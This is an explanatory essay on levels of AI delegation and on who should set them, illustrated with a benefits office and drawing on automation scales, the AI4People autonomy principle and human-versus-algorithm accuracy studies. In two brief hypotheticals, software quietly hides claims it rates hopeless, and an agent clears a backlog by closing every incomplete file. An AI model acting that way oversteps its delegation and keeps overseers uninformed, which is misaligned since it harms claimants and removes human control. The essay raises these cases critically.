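# How much decision-making power to delegate to AI systems, and who should set the level

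## What delegating a decision to a machine means

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it make, or largely settle, a decision that a person would otherwise make. A bank does this when its software approves or refuses a loan, and a driver does it to a lesser degree by following the route on a navigation app. The driver can ignore the route, but the bank's software may decide on a loan without anyone at the bank looking at the application. The level of delegation is how much of a decision the machine handles, from offering information to deciding and acting alone.

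Delegating decisions to AI systems raises the question of how much decision-making power people should hand over. It also raises the question of who is entitled to set that level, by deciding in advance which decisions go to the machine and on what terms. Someone can agree with the level and still object to who set it. For example, a doctor may think that software should read most X-rays but object when the hospital's managers order it without asking the doctors or the patients.

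The word "autonomy" has different meanings for people and machines. Human autonomy is a person's capacity and right to make decisions about their own life. Machine autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement, and it implies nothing about the machine's moral standing.

### A benefits office

Suppose a town office pays a housing allowance. A claimant submits a form listing her income, rent, savings and household. An official checks the figures against tax records and the lease, determines whether her income and savings are under the limits, and grants or refuses the claim. The official may waive the savings limit if a refusal would cause hardship. An official's legal room to choose between outcomes in an individual case is called discretion. The office has more claims than its staff can handle, and a software company offers it an AI system.

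To help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. In the office, gathering means collecting the tax record and the lease. Analysing means adding up the income and comparing it with the limit or, more ambitiously, estimating how likely the form is to contain a false statement. Choosing means granting or refusing the application, and acting means sending the payment or the letter.

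The office can automate each stage to a different degree. It might let the system fetch every record and calculate every total, and leave the choice to an official. In a neighbouring town, staff might interview each claimant and type in what they learn, and the system might then apply the limits and post the letter. Both towns could truthfully say that they use AI to process benefits, though they have delegated very different stages. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. For instance, an official who stops telephoning claimants no longer hears about the circumstances that bear on hardship.

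Keeping a person in charge of the third stage may not be enough for the office to keep the decision. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that fetching options seems a lesser task than selecting one, but if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is unclear who holds the power. Suppose the system reports "savings above limit" and leaves out the claimant's note that the money is an insurance payment after a fire. An official who then refuses the claim makes the choice, but the system's omission has largely determined it.

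### Ten levels for a single step

The best-known scale of delegation comes from underwater robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot that worked underwater unaided, so they looked for ways to get some of the benefits of automation without automating everything. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was also meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

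The best-known version of the scale is a condensed one published in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upward it acts first. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

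In the benefits office, a level 4 system recommends refusal on the official's screen, but the official still has to write the decision and send it. At level 5, the official can send the refusal letter with one click. At level 6, the system sends the refusal unless the official stops it within perhaps two days, even if nobody has opened the file. At level 10, the system refuses the claim and posts the letter, and it doesn't have to tell any official. The difference between levels 5 and 6 is larger than it looks, because if the official is off sick, the refusal waits at level 5 but goes out at level 6.

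The ten levels work best for describing one step of a decision at a time. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to the whole activity of teams of people and machines. A housing claim contains dozens of such steps. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A program that only compares a savings figure with a limit does that job entirely alone, but this reveals little about who decides the claim. The 1978 table ran to three pages and listed the human's functions (asking for options, approving an action) next to the computer's, with arrows between them, whereas the condensed list describes the computer and mostly leaves out the person. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than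 expected, and according to his book, the original paper's levels were never meant as guidance for designers.

Johnson and colleagues also distinguish two properties that the single scale blurs together. A machine can be self-sufficient, meaning it can do the task without help, or self-directed, meaning it is free from outside control. A system is self-sufficient but not self-directed if it can process a claim from form to payment but must wait for an official to press "start" before it begins and "approve" before it goes further.

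### Five roles for the person

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base a newer scale on a similar distinction. They write about AI agents, software systems that contain one or more AI models and use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with many steps. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its makers designed it to operate without user involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies these roles to the office.

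| Role of the user | What the agent does | What the user can do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions | Plans the work; starts or approves each action | The official works the file and asks for a summary of the lease |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work; takes over at any point | The agent checks the income while the official interviews the claimant |
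| Consultant | Plans and carries out most of the work | Gives advice and asks for changes, often without being able to take over | The agent prepares the decision and asks the official about hardship |
| Approver | Works alone until it hits an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or rejects; sets in advance what needs approval | The agent pays ordinary claims and sends refusals for sign-off |
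| Observer | Plans, decides and acts throughout | Reads the logs; can switch everything off | The agent handles all claims and the official watches the record |

The five roles describe a person's place in a whole piece of work, while Sheridan and Verplank graded a single step. The roles suit the office better because its staff process claims from beginning to end. But one role can correspond to more than one of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. An approver who signs off only refusals is at level 5 for refusals and at some higher level for grants.

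Feng and colleagues mainly argue that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. In their main example, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and change only the user's role. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms and offers summaries. When the user is an observer, the same agent returns a finished report with its own data analysis. A modest program can also run without supervision if its task is narrow, such as an agent that only does calculations, continuously in the background.

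This is an argument about what is possible rather than an experiment, but that is enough to support the claim. For the office, it means that the software company could sell the same model as a drafting aid or as an automatic decision-maker. The system may be good enough to decide alone, and that may be a reason to let it, but nobody is obliged to do so. If the system does decide alone, it is because somebody chose to let it.

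The separation between autonomy and capability is less clear in the way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy. They would test an agent first with no user, then add user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate would determine the agent's level. An incompetent agent designed to run unattended would fail the first round and be rated as needing an approver, or even a collaborator, so the measured level reflects ability as well as design. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and the safest reading of their claim is that capability does not determine autonomy.

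### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents more often use three coarser categories. A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is "on the loop" when the machine acts while a person watches and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" when the machine operates without direct human intervention. Some writers, however, use "in the loop" for almost any human participation.

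In the office, an official who must click "approve" on every letter is in the loop. An official who watches a screen of the day's decisions and can halt a payment is on the loop. Level 6 of the older scale, with its two-day veto, is also on-the-loop, since the system goes ahead unless someone stops it. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, describes out-of-the-loop systems as the most automated and the ones that need the greatest precautions, because people have little or no chance to correct an error while the system runs. Its example is a system that adjusts the air conditioning in buildings based on temperature and occupancy readings. A wrong reading there makes a room stuffy for an afternoon, which is much less serious than wrongly refusing a claimant who may then be unable to pay the rent.

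One office can use all three arrangements at once. For example, it might let the system send reminders unwatched, pay clear cases under supervision, and refuse only with an official's approval. Saying that an AI system "has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying which decisions this applies to.

### Deciding, and deciding who decides

These scales all describe who makes a decision, but not who may change the arrangement. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, Tan (2026) distinguishes between the two for computer software, using the terms occupancy (who executes a decision) and revision authority (who may change it). In one example, a trained model makes every choice about which data to drop from a computer's fast memory, but it cannot retrain itself or rewrite its own code. People installed the model and maintain it.

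Tan arranges decisions in layers, each of which determines the choices open to the one below. If we extend his argument to the office, the bottom layer is the ruling on one claim. Above it is the setting that determines, for example, how doubtful a claim must look before the file goes to an official. The next layers up are the program that assesses claims and then the overall design, including the checks that nobody may skip. The top layer is the purpose of the allowance and what counts as a correct decision. Tan observes that decisions near the bottom are frequent and trivial, while those near the top are rare and weighty. Rulings on claims are also frequent, but a single refusal is not trivial to the person who receives it.

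Tan treats the assignment of a decider to each point as a separate kind of decision, alongside the layers. In the office, this amounts to setting the level of delegation. Tan's definition of an "AI-native" system requires that an AI assign the deciders in the lower layers, provided that people own the purpose, the objective and the basic constraints, that every revision passes a check, and that a fallback without AI stays ready. If officials approved nearly all of such a system's recommendations for single tenants, the system might stop sending them those files and so raise its own level of delegation. The office would then have given up some of what the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues call "meta-autonomy", a person's retained power to decide which decisions to take and which to delegate.

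"Autonomy" now refers both to a system's ability to act without a person's involvement and to its authority to revise its own rules. A system might decide every claim alone, under rules that only the town council can change. Feng and colleagues would give it the highest level of autonomy, with the official as a mere observer, while Tan would say it has none. Machine autonomy here means the first property, so the second needs its own name. The same distinction applies to overrides, since an official may reverse one refusal, while the council may withdraw the delegation and return all claims to its staff.

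### Who might set the level

Several parties can influence the level of delegation in the benefits office, and they may want different things. The developer, the company that built the system, determines which arrangements the product allows, such as whether anyone can turn off the approval step. The deployer is the organisation using the system, here the office, which chooses among those arrangements under pressure from its backlog. The official is the user, who works with the system daily and may read each recommendation closely or hardly at all. The legislature writes the law on the allowance and can require, permit or forbid automatic decisions. The claimant is the affected person, whose claim the office decides.

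Feng and colleagues write mainly for developers and users, and they also propose an outside body that would issue "autonomy certificates" to cap an agent's level. Their scheme has no separate role for claimants. They define the user as whoever first requests the agent's services, which in the office is normally the official who opens the file. A claimant whose online form starts the system might count as a user under that definition, but she would have none of the controls in the table. She could not edit the agent's work, reject its proposal or switch it off.

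When someone uses an AI system to sort their own email, the deployer, the user and, for the most part, the affected person are the same individual. That person can change how much they delegate at any time and suffers most of the harm from a bad choice. In an office that processes claims, these are different people. Managers would save money by removing the approval step, but any wrong refusals would go to claimants, who usually had no part in choosing the system.

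## The view that humans must keep the power to decide what to delegate

A common view in AI ethics is that people may delegate decisions to machines as long as they keep the power to choose which ones. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) gives an influential version of this view, called the principle of autonomy. AI4People was a European project in which a committee of experts, chaired by Floridi, drew up principles and recommendations for AI policy. The committee holds that people who adopt AI should balance the decision-making power they keep with the power they delegate.

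The principle does not set how much humans should delegate. A benefits office could automate nearly all of its work and still comply, while an office that automates very little could breach the principle if the software took over a step that nobody had meant to give up. Floridi and colleagues warn that fear or misconceived regulation could lead a society to underuse AI and lose its benefits. They also worry that people will delegate important decisions that should stay at least partly under human supervision, and will then be unable to monitor the systems or repair the harm.

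### From patients to adopters of AI

The principle comes from medical ethics, which commonly works with four principles: do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and be just. Floridi and colleagues compared these with 47 AI principles from six published sets and found a close fit. They added a fifth, "explicability", because often only experts can understand how AI works.

In medicine, autonomy means that individuals have a right to decide which treatments they receive. Floridi and colleagues observe that patients most often lose this autonomy involuntarily, when they lack the mental capacity to decide in their own interests. People who adopt AI, by contrast, willingly cede some of their power to decide, although they are able to use it. The ethical question is therefore how much of that power it is wise for them to give up, rather than who may decide in their place, as it is for a doctor with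 an unconscious patient.

Patients and people who adopt AI systems differ less than this contrast suggests. Capable patients also cede decisions willingly, as when someone tells a surgeon to do whatever she thinks best. And many people are subject to a machine's decisions without having chosen to use it. The housing claimant is as capable of deciding as the adopter, but other people chose the office's software for her, as they would make choices for an unconscious patient.

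Floridi and colleagues do not mention another difference from medicine, where a patient's right covers her own body. An official who rules on a claim exercises authority over someone else's income. When the office delegates that ruling, it gives up some of its authority, but nobody in the office loses any control over their own life. The word "autonomy" therefore suits a person who lets an app plan her route much better than a public body that delegates its rulings.

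Floridi and Cowls restated the principle more briefly in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They kept the sentence about willingly ceding power but left out the comparison with patients who lose it involuntarily.

### What the source documents ask for

Floridi and colleagues present the principle as a synthesis of earlier work. They find autonomy explicitly stated in four of their six documents, and the requirements in those four differ.

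The Asilomar AI Principles come closest to this view. They came out of a January 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. The sixteenth principle says that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", to achieve objectives that humans have chosen. It puts no limit on what people may delegate, so the managers of the benefits office would comply with it even if they decided to automate every refusal.

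The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, also supports people's ability to choose "whether, when and how to delegate". But the group, which advises the European Commission, adds that systems must be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene, or to shut them down if they think morality requires it. The group also infers from human dignity that it is wrong to manage and decide about people as one manages objects or data, even where this is technically possible. An office that knowingly automated everything would satisfy the Asilomar principle but might well breach the group's principles.

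The group also objects to calling machines autonomous. In its view, autonomy is the capacity of persons to make laws for themselves and choose their own goals, so a machine cannot have it. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, likewise warned in its guidance on ethical design against uncritically attributing human-style autonomy to machines. Floridi and colleagues still write of restricting "the autonomy of machines", and *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026) notes that the European AI Act has since defined an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy".

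A House of Lords committee took a different approach in April 2018. The last of its five principles is that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018). Floridi and colleagues call this stance narrower than the others. It does cover fewer decisions, but it is stricter about them, because it forbids a delegation that people might freely choose. For example, a government that deliberately let a weapon select its own targets would have exercised its power to decide what to delegate, but the committee would still object.

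The Montréal Declaration is the hardest to fit into the synthesis. Floridi and colleagues quote a sentence from a draft that called on AI developers to promote the autonomy of human beings and control the autonomy of computer systems. They read this as a call for balance between human and machine decisions, though promoting one and controlling the other is not quite the same as balancing them. The draft was still open for public comment. According to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders took part in workshops on it, and the preliminary text, which was built on seven values, grew into one with ten principles.

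The quoted sentence does not appear in the final *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Declaration's autonomy principle concerns people's control over their own lives and surroundings. For example, it rules out using AI to impose a lifestyle through surveillance or to create dependency by capturing attention. The rule on delegation comes under the responsibility principle. When a decision affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, a human must make the final decision if time and circumstance permit. Refusing a housing allowance affects someone's quality of life, so under this rule the office could not leave refusals to the software merely because it had chosen to.

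All four documents place some value on human control, but only the Asilomar principle and the European group's statement directly address choosing what to delegate. Floridi and Cowls concede that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things. They also note that every set of principles came from an initiative with global scope or a western liberal democracy, and that their framework would benefit from other perspectives.

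Floridi and Cowls report that the European Commission's expert group on AI largely adopted the framework in its ethics guidelines, which in turn influenced the OECD's recommendation on AI. They disclose that Floridi chaired AI4People and was also a member of the expert group. The adoption is good evidence of the principle's influence, but weaker evidence that different groups arrived at it independently.

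### Deciding to delegate, step by step

Floridi and colleagues use "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model, to mean that "humans should always retain the power to *decide which decisions to take*". Under this model, the benefits office would first list the decisions in a housing claim, such as whether the lease is valid, whether savings exceed the limit and whether a refusal would cause hardship. Someone would then choose which of these a person will take.

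The office may hand a decision to software when "overriding reasons, such as efficacy" outweigh the loss of control, so control matters even when the software performs well. Letting software add up a claimant's income gives up very little control, because officials had little to decide. The law gave officials discretion to judge hardship, so the office would lose more control by handing that judgment to software and would need a stronger reason.

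Finally, humans must in principle be able to override every delegation, which Floridi and colleagues describe as "deciding to decide again". Their example is a pilot who can turn off the autopilot and take back full control of the aeroplane. While it is on, the autopilot makes each small correction to the plane's height or heading, but the pilot still controls whether it continues to do so.

The autopilot example favours this view. The pilot is in the cockpit, has the training to fly the plane and will share the consequences if it crashes. She also gets control back at once. If the benefits office switches its system off after three years, the officials who knew how to assess hardship may have left. Turning off an autopilot also affects only the rest of the flight. Withdrawing the delegation at the benefits office would likewise affect only later decisions, so a claimant who has already lost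 her flat would still need someone to reverse the refusal itself. The words "in principle" mean only that an override must be possible, and evidence is needed to show whether people manage to use one.

With "always" in the first step, the most natural reading is that efficacy can be a reason to give up a particular decision, but never the power to choose which decisions to delegate. Many people treat their savings this way. They let an adviser pick the investments but would not give up the right to dismiss the adviser. Floridi and Cowls dropped "always" in 2019 and wrote only that humans "should retain" the power, which makes it less clear whether a large enough gain in efficacy could justify giving up the power too.

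Floridi and colleagues' remark on "self-nudging" shows why giving up a choice need not mean losing autonomy. They compare an algorithm that steers people towards behaviour they have chosen for themselves with not buying chocolate because one earlier chose to go on a diet. An earlier version of the paper, Cowls and Floridi's *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, referred to people who "need to be on a diet". The later paper replaces the need with a choice, and adds that self-nudging is the only kind of nudging that preserves autonomy. The change matters because someone who needs a diet but never chose one is being steered by others.

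Floridi and colleagues also deny that people must lose agency in proportion to what they delegate. This is consistent with their talk of a balance between the decisions people keep and those they delegate, because the number of decisions a person takes is a poor measure of what she can do. If software checks the rent and income figures, an official may have time to telephone claimants about hardship, and she then has more influence over the decisions that matter. This depends on how the office uses the time saved, since it could just as well give her twice as many files.

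### Knowing how the machine would act

Floridi and colleagues write that the "decision about who should decide" must rest on knowledge of how AI would act in people's place. The principle therefore depends on explicability, which they divide into intelligibility (how the system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

For the benefits office, this means finding out how the software treats unusual claims before signing the contract. Suppose the software counts an insurance payment after a fire as savings. If managers know this, they can reserve such claims for officials. Otherwise, they have agreed to delegate without knowingly agreeing to refuse fire victims. A claimant who is refused needs a different explanation after the decision, one that tells her why her claim failed. The paper's recommendation on explicability mostly concerns this second kind of explanation.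 Under it, individuals should be able to obtain a clear account of how a decision was made, especially when something has gone wrong. That account may help her appeal, but it comes too late to inform the office's choice to delegate.

The requirement is hard to meet when a system has learned its behaviour from data. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies wrote that nobody could understand exactly how AlphaGo had beaten the human champion at Go. The philosopher Susan Schneider raised a harder case in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), a set of interviews about the Asilomar principle. She doubted that people could know whether to trust a system vastly smarter than themselves, because the usual methods of verification seem to fail.

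A defender can answer that people do not need to understand a system fully to choose to delegate to it. Patients rely on surgeons without following their reasoning. The office could run its software on several thousand old claims and compare the results with officials' decisions. This test would show how the system tends to act, which is the knowledge that Floridi and colleagues ask for. It works less well for rare circumstances missing from the old claims.

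### Whose power it is

Under the principle, "humans" must retain the power to decide, and "we" cede some of it when "we" adopt AI. These words are clear when someone delegates only her own affairs, but in the benefits office they could refer to several people. If "we" means the deployer, the office complies as long as its managers chose the system and can cancel it. If "we" means the user, the official must be able to take a file back from the system. If "we" means society, the legislature or the town's voters should choose, and they might outvote the claimants. None of these readings gives the claimant any control.

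Care robots raise the same difficulty. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (2021) applies the principle to robots that look after elderly people, and describes human autonomy as a balance between delegating decisions and keeping as much freedom of choice as possible. That wording favours keeping decisions more than AI4People's does. It also matters whose freedom is counted, because a care home may buy the robot and set its routines, while the robot organises the resident's day.

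Floridi and colleagues concede that the capacity to decide what to delegate is not equally distributed across society. Returning to medicine, they ask whether humans are the patient receiving the "treatment" of AI or the doctor prescribing it, and answer that "we" could be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. They call the situation inherently unequal, because a small fraction of humanity designs technologies that change almost everyone else's life.

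They leave this inequality to the principle of justice, but say little about it there. Under justice they discuss ending discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI and preventing new harms, such as damage to existing social structures. A claimant might get all of this, including a fair decision and a faster payment, and still have no say in whether a machine handles her claim.

The best reply is that a principle can establish that a power must exist without naming its holder. People can agree that every accused person should have a trial before they settle how to appoint judges. Floridi and colleagues also call for public participation in assessing which tasks should not go to AI. This is a fair defence of the principle as a starting point, but until somebody names the holder, the manager who chose the software and the claimant who objects to it can both cite the principle in their favour.

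### Which decisions and which reasons

Floridi and colleagues say that the central point is to protect the value of human choice "at least for significant decisions". They don't define "significant". An official might call any refused claim significant, while a manager who sees 40,000 claims a year might reserve the word for changes in policy. Floridi and Cowls dropped the phrase in 2019, which removed the vague word but also the only indication of where human choice matters most.

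"Overriding reasons" is equally open to interpretation. The only example given is efficacy, which nearly every software seller promises. If any gain in efficacy is enough, the office can always justify delegating, and the principle rules out very little. The principle has more force if the gain must be great enough to defeat a serious objection, but then someone has to judge how serious the loss of control is. There is no common unit for comparing a wait that is a week shorter with an official's freedom to waive the savings limit.

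One defence is that general principles are meant to be vague. Floridi and Cowls describe their framework as an architecture within which others can develop laws, rules and standards for particular sectors. The philosopher Patrick Lin similarly told Conn in an interview that the amount of human control needed depends on the kind of decision and its context. A single threshold for both spam filters and housing claims would probably be wrong for one of them.

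The Montréal rule is worded more definitely. It specifies what is at stake (life, quality of life or reputation), so a housing office can tell that the rule applies to it. But the rule holds only "where time and circumstance permit", and an office with a long backlog could argue that time does not permit. A more specific test leaves less to dispute, but someone must still judge the exceptions.

### Whether anyone could break the rule

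In the same interviews, the psychologist Joshua Greene raised a more basic doubt. He said it was unclear what it would mean to violate the Asilomar principle, since people build AI systems and so have in some sense delegated every decision a system makes. If that is right, every possible arrangement satisfies the principle, so it cannot help anyone choose among them.

Greene took the principle to mean that people should consciously choose which decisions a machine makes. In his example, the person in charge of a walking robot has accepted that it will decide where each foot lands as long as it obeys her higher-level commands. On this reading, people break the principle when they let a machine take over a decision without choosing to. Suppose that an update to the benefits software begins to hide claims that it rates as hopeless. The officials still approve everything they see, but nobody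 at the office has chosen to let the machine reject the rest. Floridi and colleagues describe a slower version of this danger, in which people change their behaviour in unplanned ways to suit the routines that make automation work.

Greene's second doubt is harder to answer. When a machine can act flexibly on an open-ended instruction, he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that he must not break the law or spend all the company's money, because she relies on assumptions they share. An AI agent told to clear the backlog of housing claims might close every file with a missing document, a decision nobody had reserved for humans because it hadn't occurred to them. The decide-to-delegate model works best when people can list the decisions in advance.

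The office can respond by requiring human approval for whole types of action. Feng and colleagues describe an approver role in which the user specifies beforehand what needs her consent. An official in that role could require approval for anything that ends a claim, whatever the agent's reason. She could then review many unexpected actions before they happen, but not a harmful action of a type that nobody had considered.

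Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told Conn that people have already surrendered control in some fields, such as stock trading and power grids, because these are too fast and complex for meaningful human control. This is a strong objection to requiring a person to approve each trade. Meta-autonomy requires less, since a firm can let a program trade in milliseconds and still decide each morning whether to run it. But if the firm could no longer do business without the program, that decision would be a formality, and the objection would apply to meta-autonomy too.

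### Autonomy beyond the choice to delegate

A person could keep every power that the decide-to-delegate model describes and still have little autonomy. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies associates autonomy with self-awareness and with living by one's own reasons and values. If a news app has gradually shaped what a user cares about, her decision to keep it may owe more to the app than to her, even if she chose it freely and can delete it at any time. Under the model, she has lost no autonomy, because she decided to delegate and can decide again.

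Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, give a fuller account, in which human autonomy has several dimensions and rests on "sociotechnical bases", the technical and social conditions that support or hinder it. These conditions include consent to data collection, the computing task, the design of the interface, institutions, and society at large. The choice to delegate is one of them. In the benefits office, a claimant's autonomy may depend more on whether she could refuse to share her bank records, or whether the online form lets her explain the fire, than on who signs the decision.

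Floridi and colleagues could fairly answer that they never meant meta-autonomy to cover all of this. Elsewhere in the paper they insist that constant nudging by AI systems should serve people's self-determination, and they warn that doctors and pilots may lose skills that society will need if the machines fail. This defends the paper as a whole better than it defends the decide-to-delegate model, which has no test for manipulation or lost skill. Under that model, a pilot who has forgotten how to land still has the power to decide, because they can turn off the autopilot.

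*Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes an earlier finding that researchers have paid significantly less attention to autonomy than to fairness or explainability, but adds that interest is now growing. The paper's table of key documents in AI ethics begins with the 2018 sentence about retaining the power to decide.

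## The view that decisions should go to whoever decides better

Floridi and colleagues accept efficacy as one reason to delegate a decision. On a rival view, efficacy is nearly the only reason, so a decision should go to whoever makes it better, person or machine, once the cost of making it is included. The moral case for this view starts with the people whom decisions affect. Suppose a machine would wrongly refuse 100 fewer housing claimants a year than the officials do. If the office keeps its officials for the sake of human control, 100 more people go without rent money each year, and it is hard to say what they get in return. Joseph Raz's account of legitimate authority gives the view some philosophical support, but most of the evidence for it comes from psychology and economics.

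### Statistical rules and expert judgment

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of about 20 studies of forecasts such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. Each study compared an expert's judgment with a statistical rule, a formula that combines recorded facts in a fixed way. The experts had the same information as the rule and never did better. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to experts who had also interviewed the person, and he still found no evidence in the experts' favour.

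In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies comparing human and mechanical predictions. According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), they found mechanical predictions 10% more accurate on average, though some studies showed no difference and in a few the humans did better. Three of the 136 studies measured accuracy in predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and in those humans and machines were about equally accurate. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's count, in which experts did better in no more than 5% of the studies.

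The formula can be simple. Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, Robyn Dawes presented evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a formula giving every factor the same weight predicts better than expert intuition. In the benefits office, such a formula might flag doubtful claims by adding one point each for a missing payslip, an unsigned lease and a recently changed bank account.

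According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), Meehl's result requires few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and success measured on average. To see why rules do well under these conditions, suppose that 100 claims look identical on the record and 70 of them are ineligible. A rule of refusing all 100 is right 70 times. An official who refuses 70 of them on hunches unrelated to eligibility will be right about 58 times, because she refuses 49 of the ineligible claimants and pays 9 of the eligible ones. She can beat the rule only if her hunches contain information that is missing from the record. But the rule also refuses all 30 eligible claimants, which is easy to overlook when only the average counts.

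### Judges and bail

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must wait for trial in jail. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) recounts how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on 758,027 cases from New York City to predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again. They simulated a policy of jailing the people with the highest predicted risk. The policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

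Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the bail study, later described two faults in how judges decide. They misjudge risk, releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. They are also inconsistent, since different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and one judge treats similar cases differently from day to day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this inconsistency "noise" in their 2021 book of that name.

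Inconsistent errors still count when they average out to zero. Mean squared error, a common measure, equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Suppose one official always overestimates a claimant's income by 100, while another overestimates it by 100 half the time and underestimates it by 100 the other half. The second official's average error is zero, but both have a mean squared error of 10,000. A fixed formula removes the inconsistency because it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, though it can still be consistently wrong. AI systems that generate text may lack this consistency, because they can answer the same question differently each time.

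More recent evidence is less favourable to machines. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research from 2010 to 2025 on tools that estimate risk for criminal courts, and found mixed results when algorithms were compared with human judgment. Six tools for pretrial decisions scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure, the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend as riskier than one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. According to *Psychological AI*, US courts have consulted the commercial tool COMPAS about more than a million defendants, yet it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

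Medicine also provides counter-evidence. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to doctors' judgment. Missing fewer diagnoses generally meant raising more false alarms, and no formula did better than the doctors on both measures.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework helps explain why the results differ. An algorithm uses recorded facts. A judge also uses relevant information that nobody recorded, such as signs of remorse, and is affected by irrelevant influences, such as her own tiredness. She should do better than the algorithm when the unrecorded information improves her decisions more than the irrelevant influences worsen them. A benefits official may learn about a fire by phoning the claimant, or she may be short-tempered at the end of the day. The office therefore cannot tell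 from results about parole or pneumonia who would decide its claims better. The court evidence is also of little use for judging the newest AI, because most of the tools in use are older statistical scoring systems. The bail model was more advanced, but its gains came from a simulation.

### The rule as a calculation

The performance view can be written as a rule. Delegate a decision when the machine's cost plus its expected loss from errors is below the human's:

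*machine's cost + (machine's error rate × L) < human's cost + (human's error rate × L)*

Here L is the loss from one wrong decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official costs 40 a claim and errs in 5% of cases, while a machine costs 1 and errs in 7%. The machine saves 39 on every claim but makes two more errors per hundred. Its total cost is lower only if 0.02 × L is less than 39, which means L must be below 1,950. The total per claim is 71 for the machine and 90 for the official if L is 1,000, but 211 for the machine and 190 for the official if L is 3,000.

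The view can therefore favor a cheaper but less accurate decider. At 40,000 claims a year, the machine saves 1.56 million in processing costs, which the town could spend on higher allowances or on officials who visit claimants at home.

The office can also apply the rule to each kind of claim separately, so a defender of the performance view has no reason to want everything automated. If the machine errs in only 1% of claims from tenants with a single employer, it should decide those claims. If it errs in 20% of claims that involve hardship, those should stay with an official whose error rate is 5%, assuming an error costs 1,000.

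### Two kinds of error

A single figure for L counts all errors as equally bad. But a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her home, while a wrongful payment costs the town money. The next table splits the same overall error rates into these two kinds, again using invented numbers.

| | Official | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of processing a claim | 40 | 1 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1% | 4% |
| Wrongful payments | 4% | 3% |
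| Total per claim if either error costs 1,000 | 90 | 71 |
| Total per claim if a wrongful refusal costs 3,000 and a wrongful payment 1,000 | 110 | 151 |

The same machine does better than the same official when both errors count equally, and worse when a wrongful refusal counts three times as much as a wrongful payment. If a wrongful payment is given a weight of 1,000, the official does better once the weight on a wrongful refusal exceeds about 1,633. A heavier weight on refusals would instead favour the machine if officials made most of the wrongful refusals.

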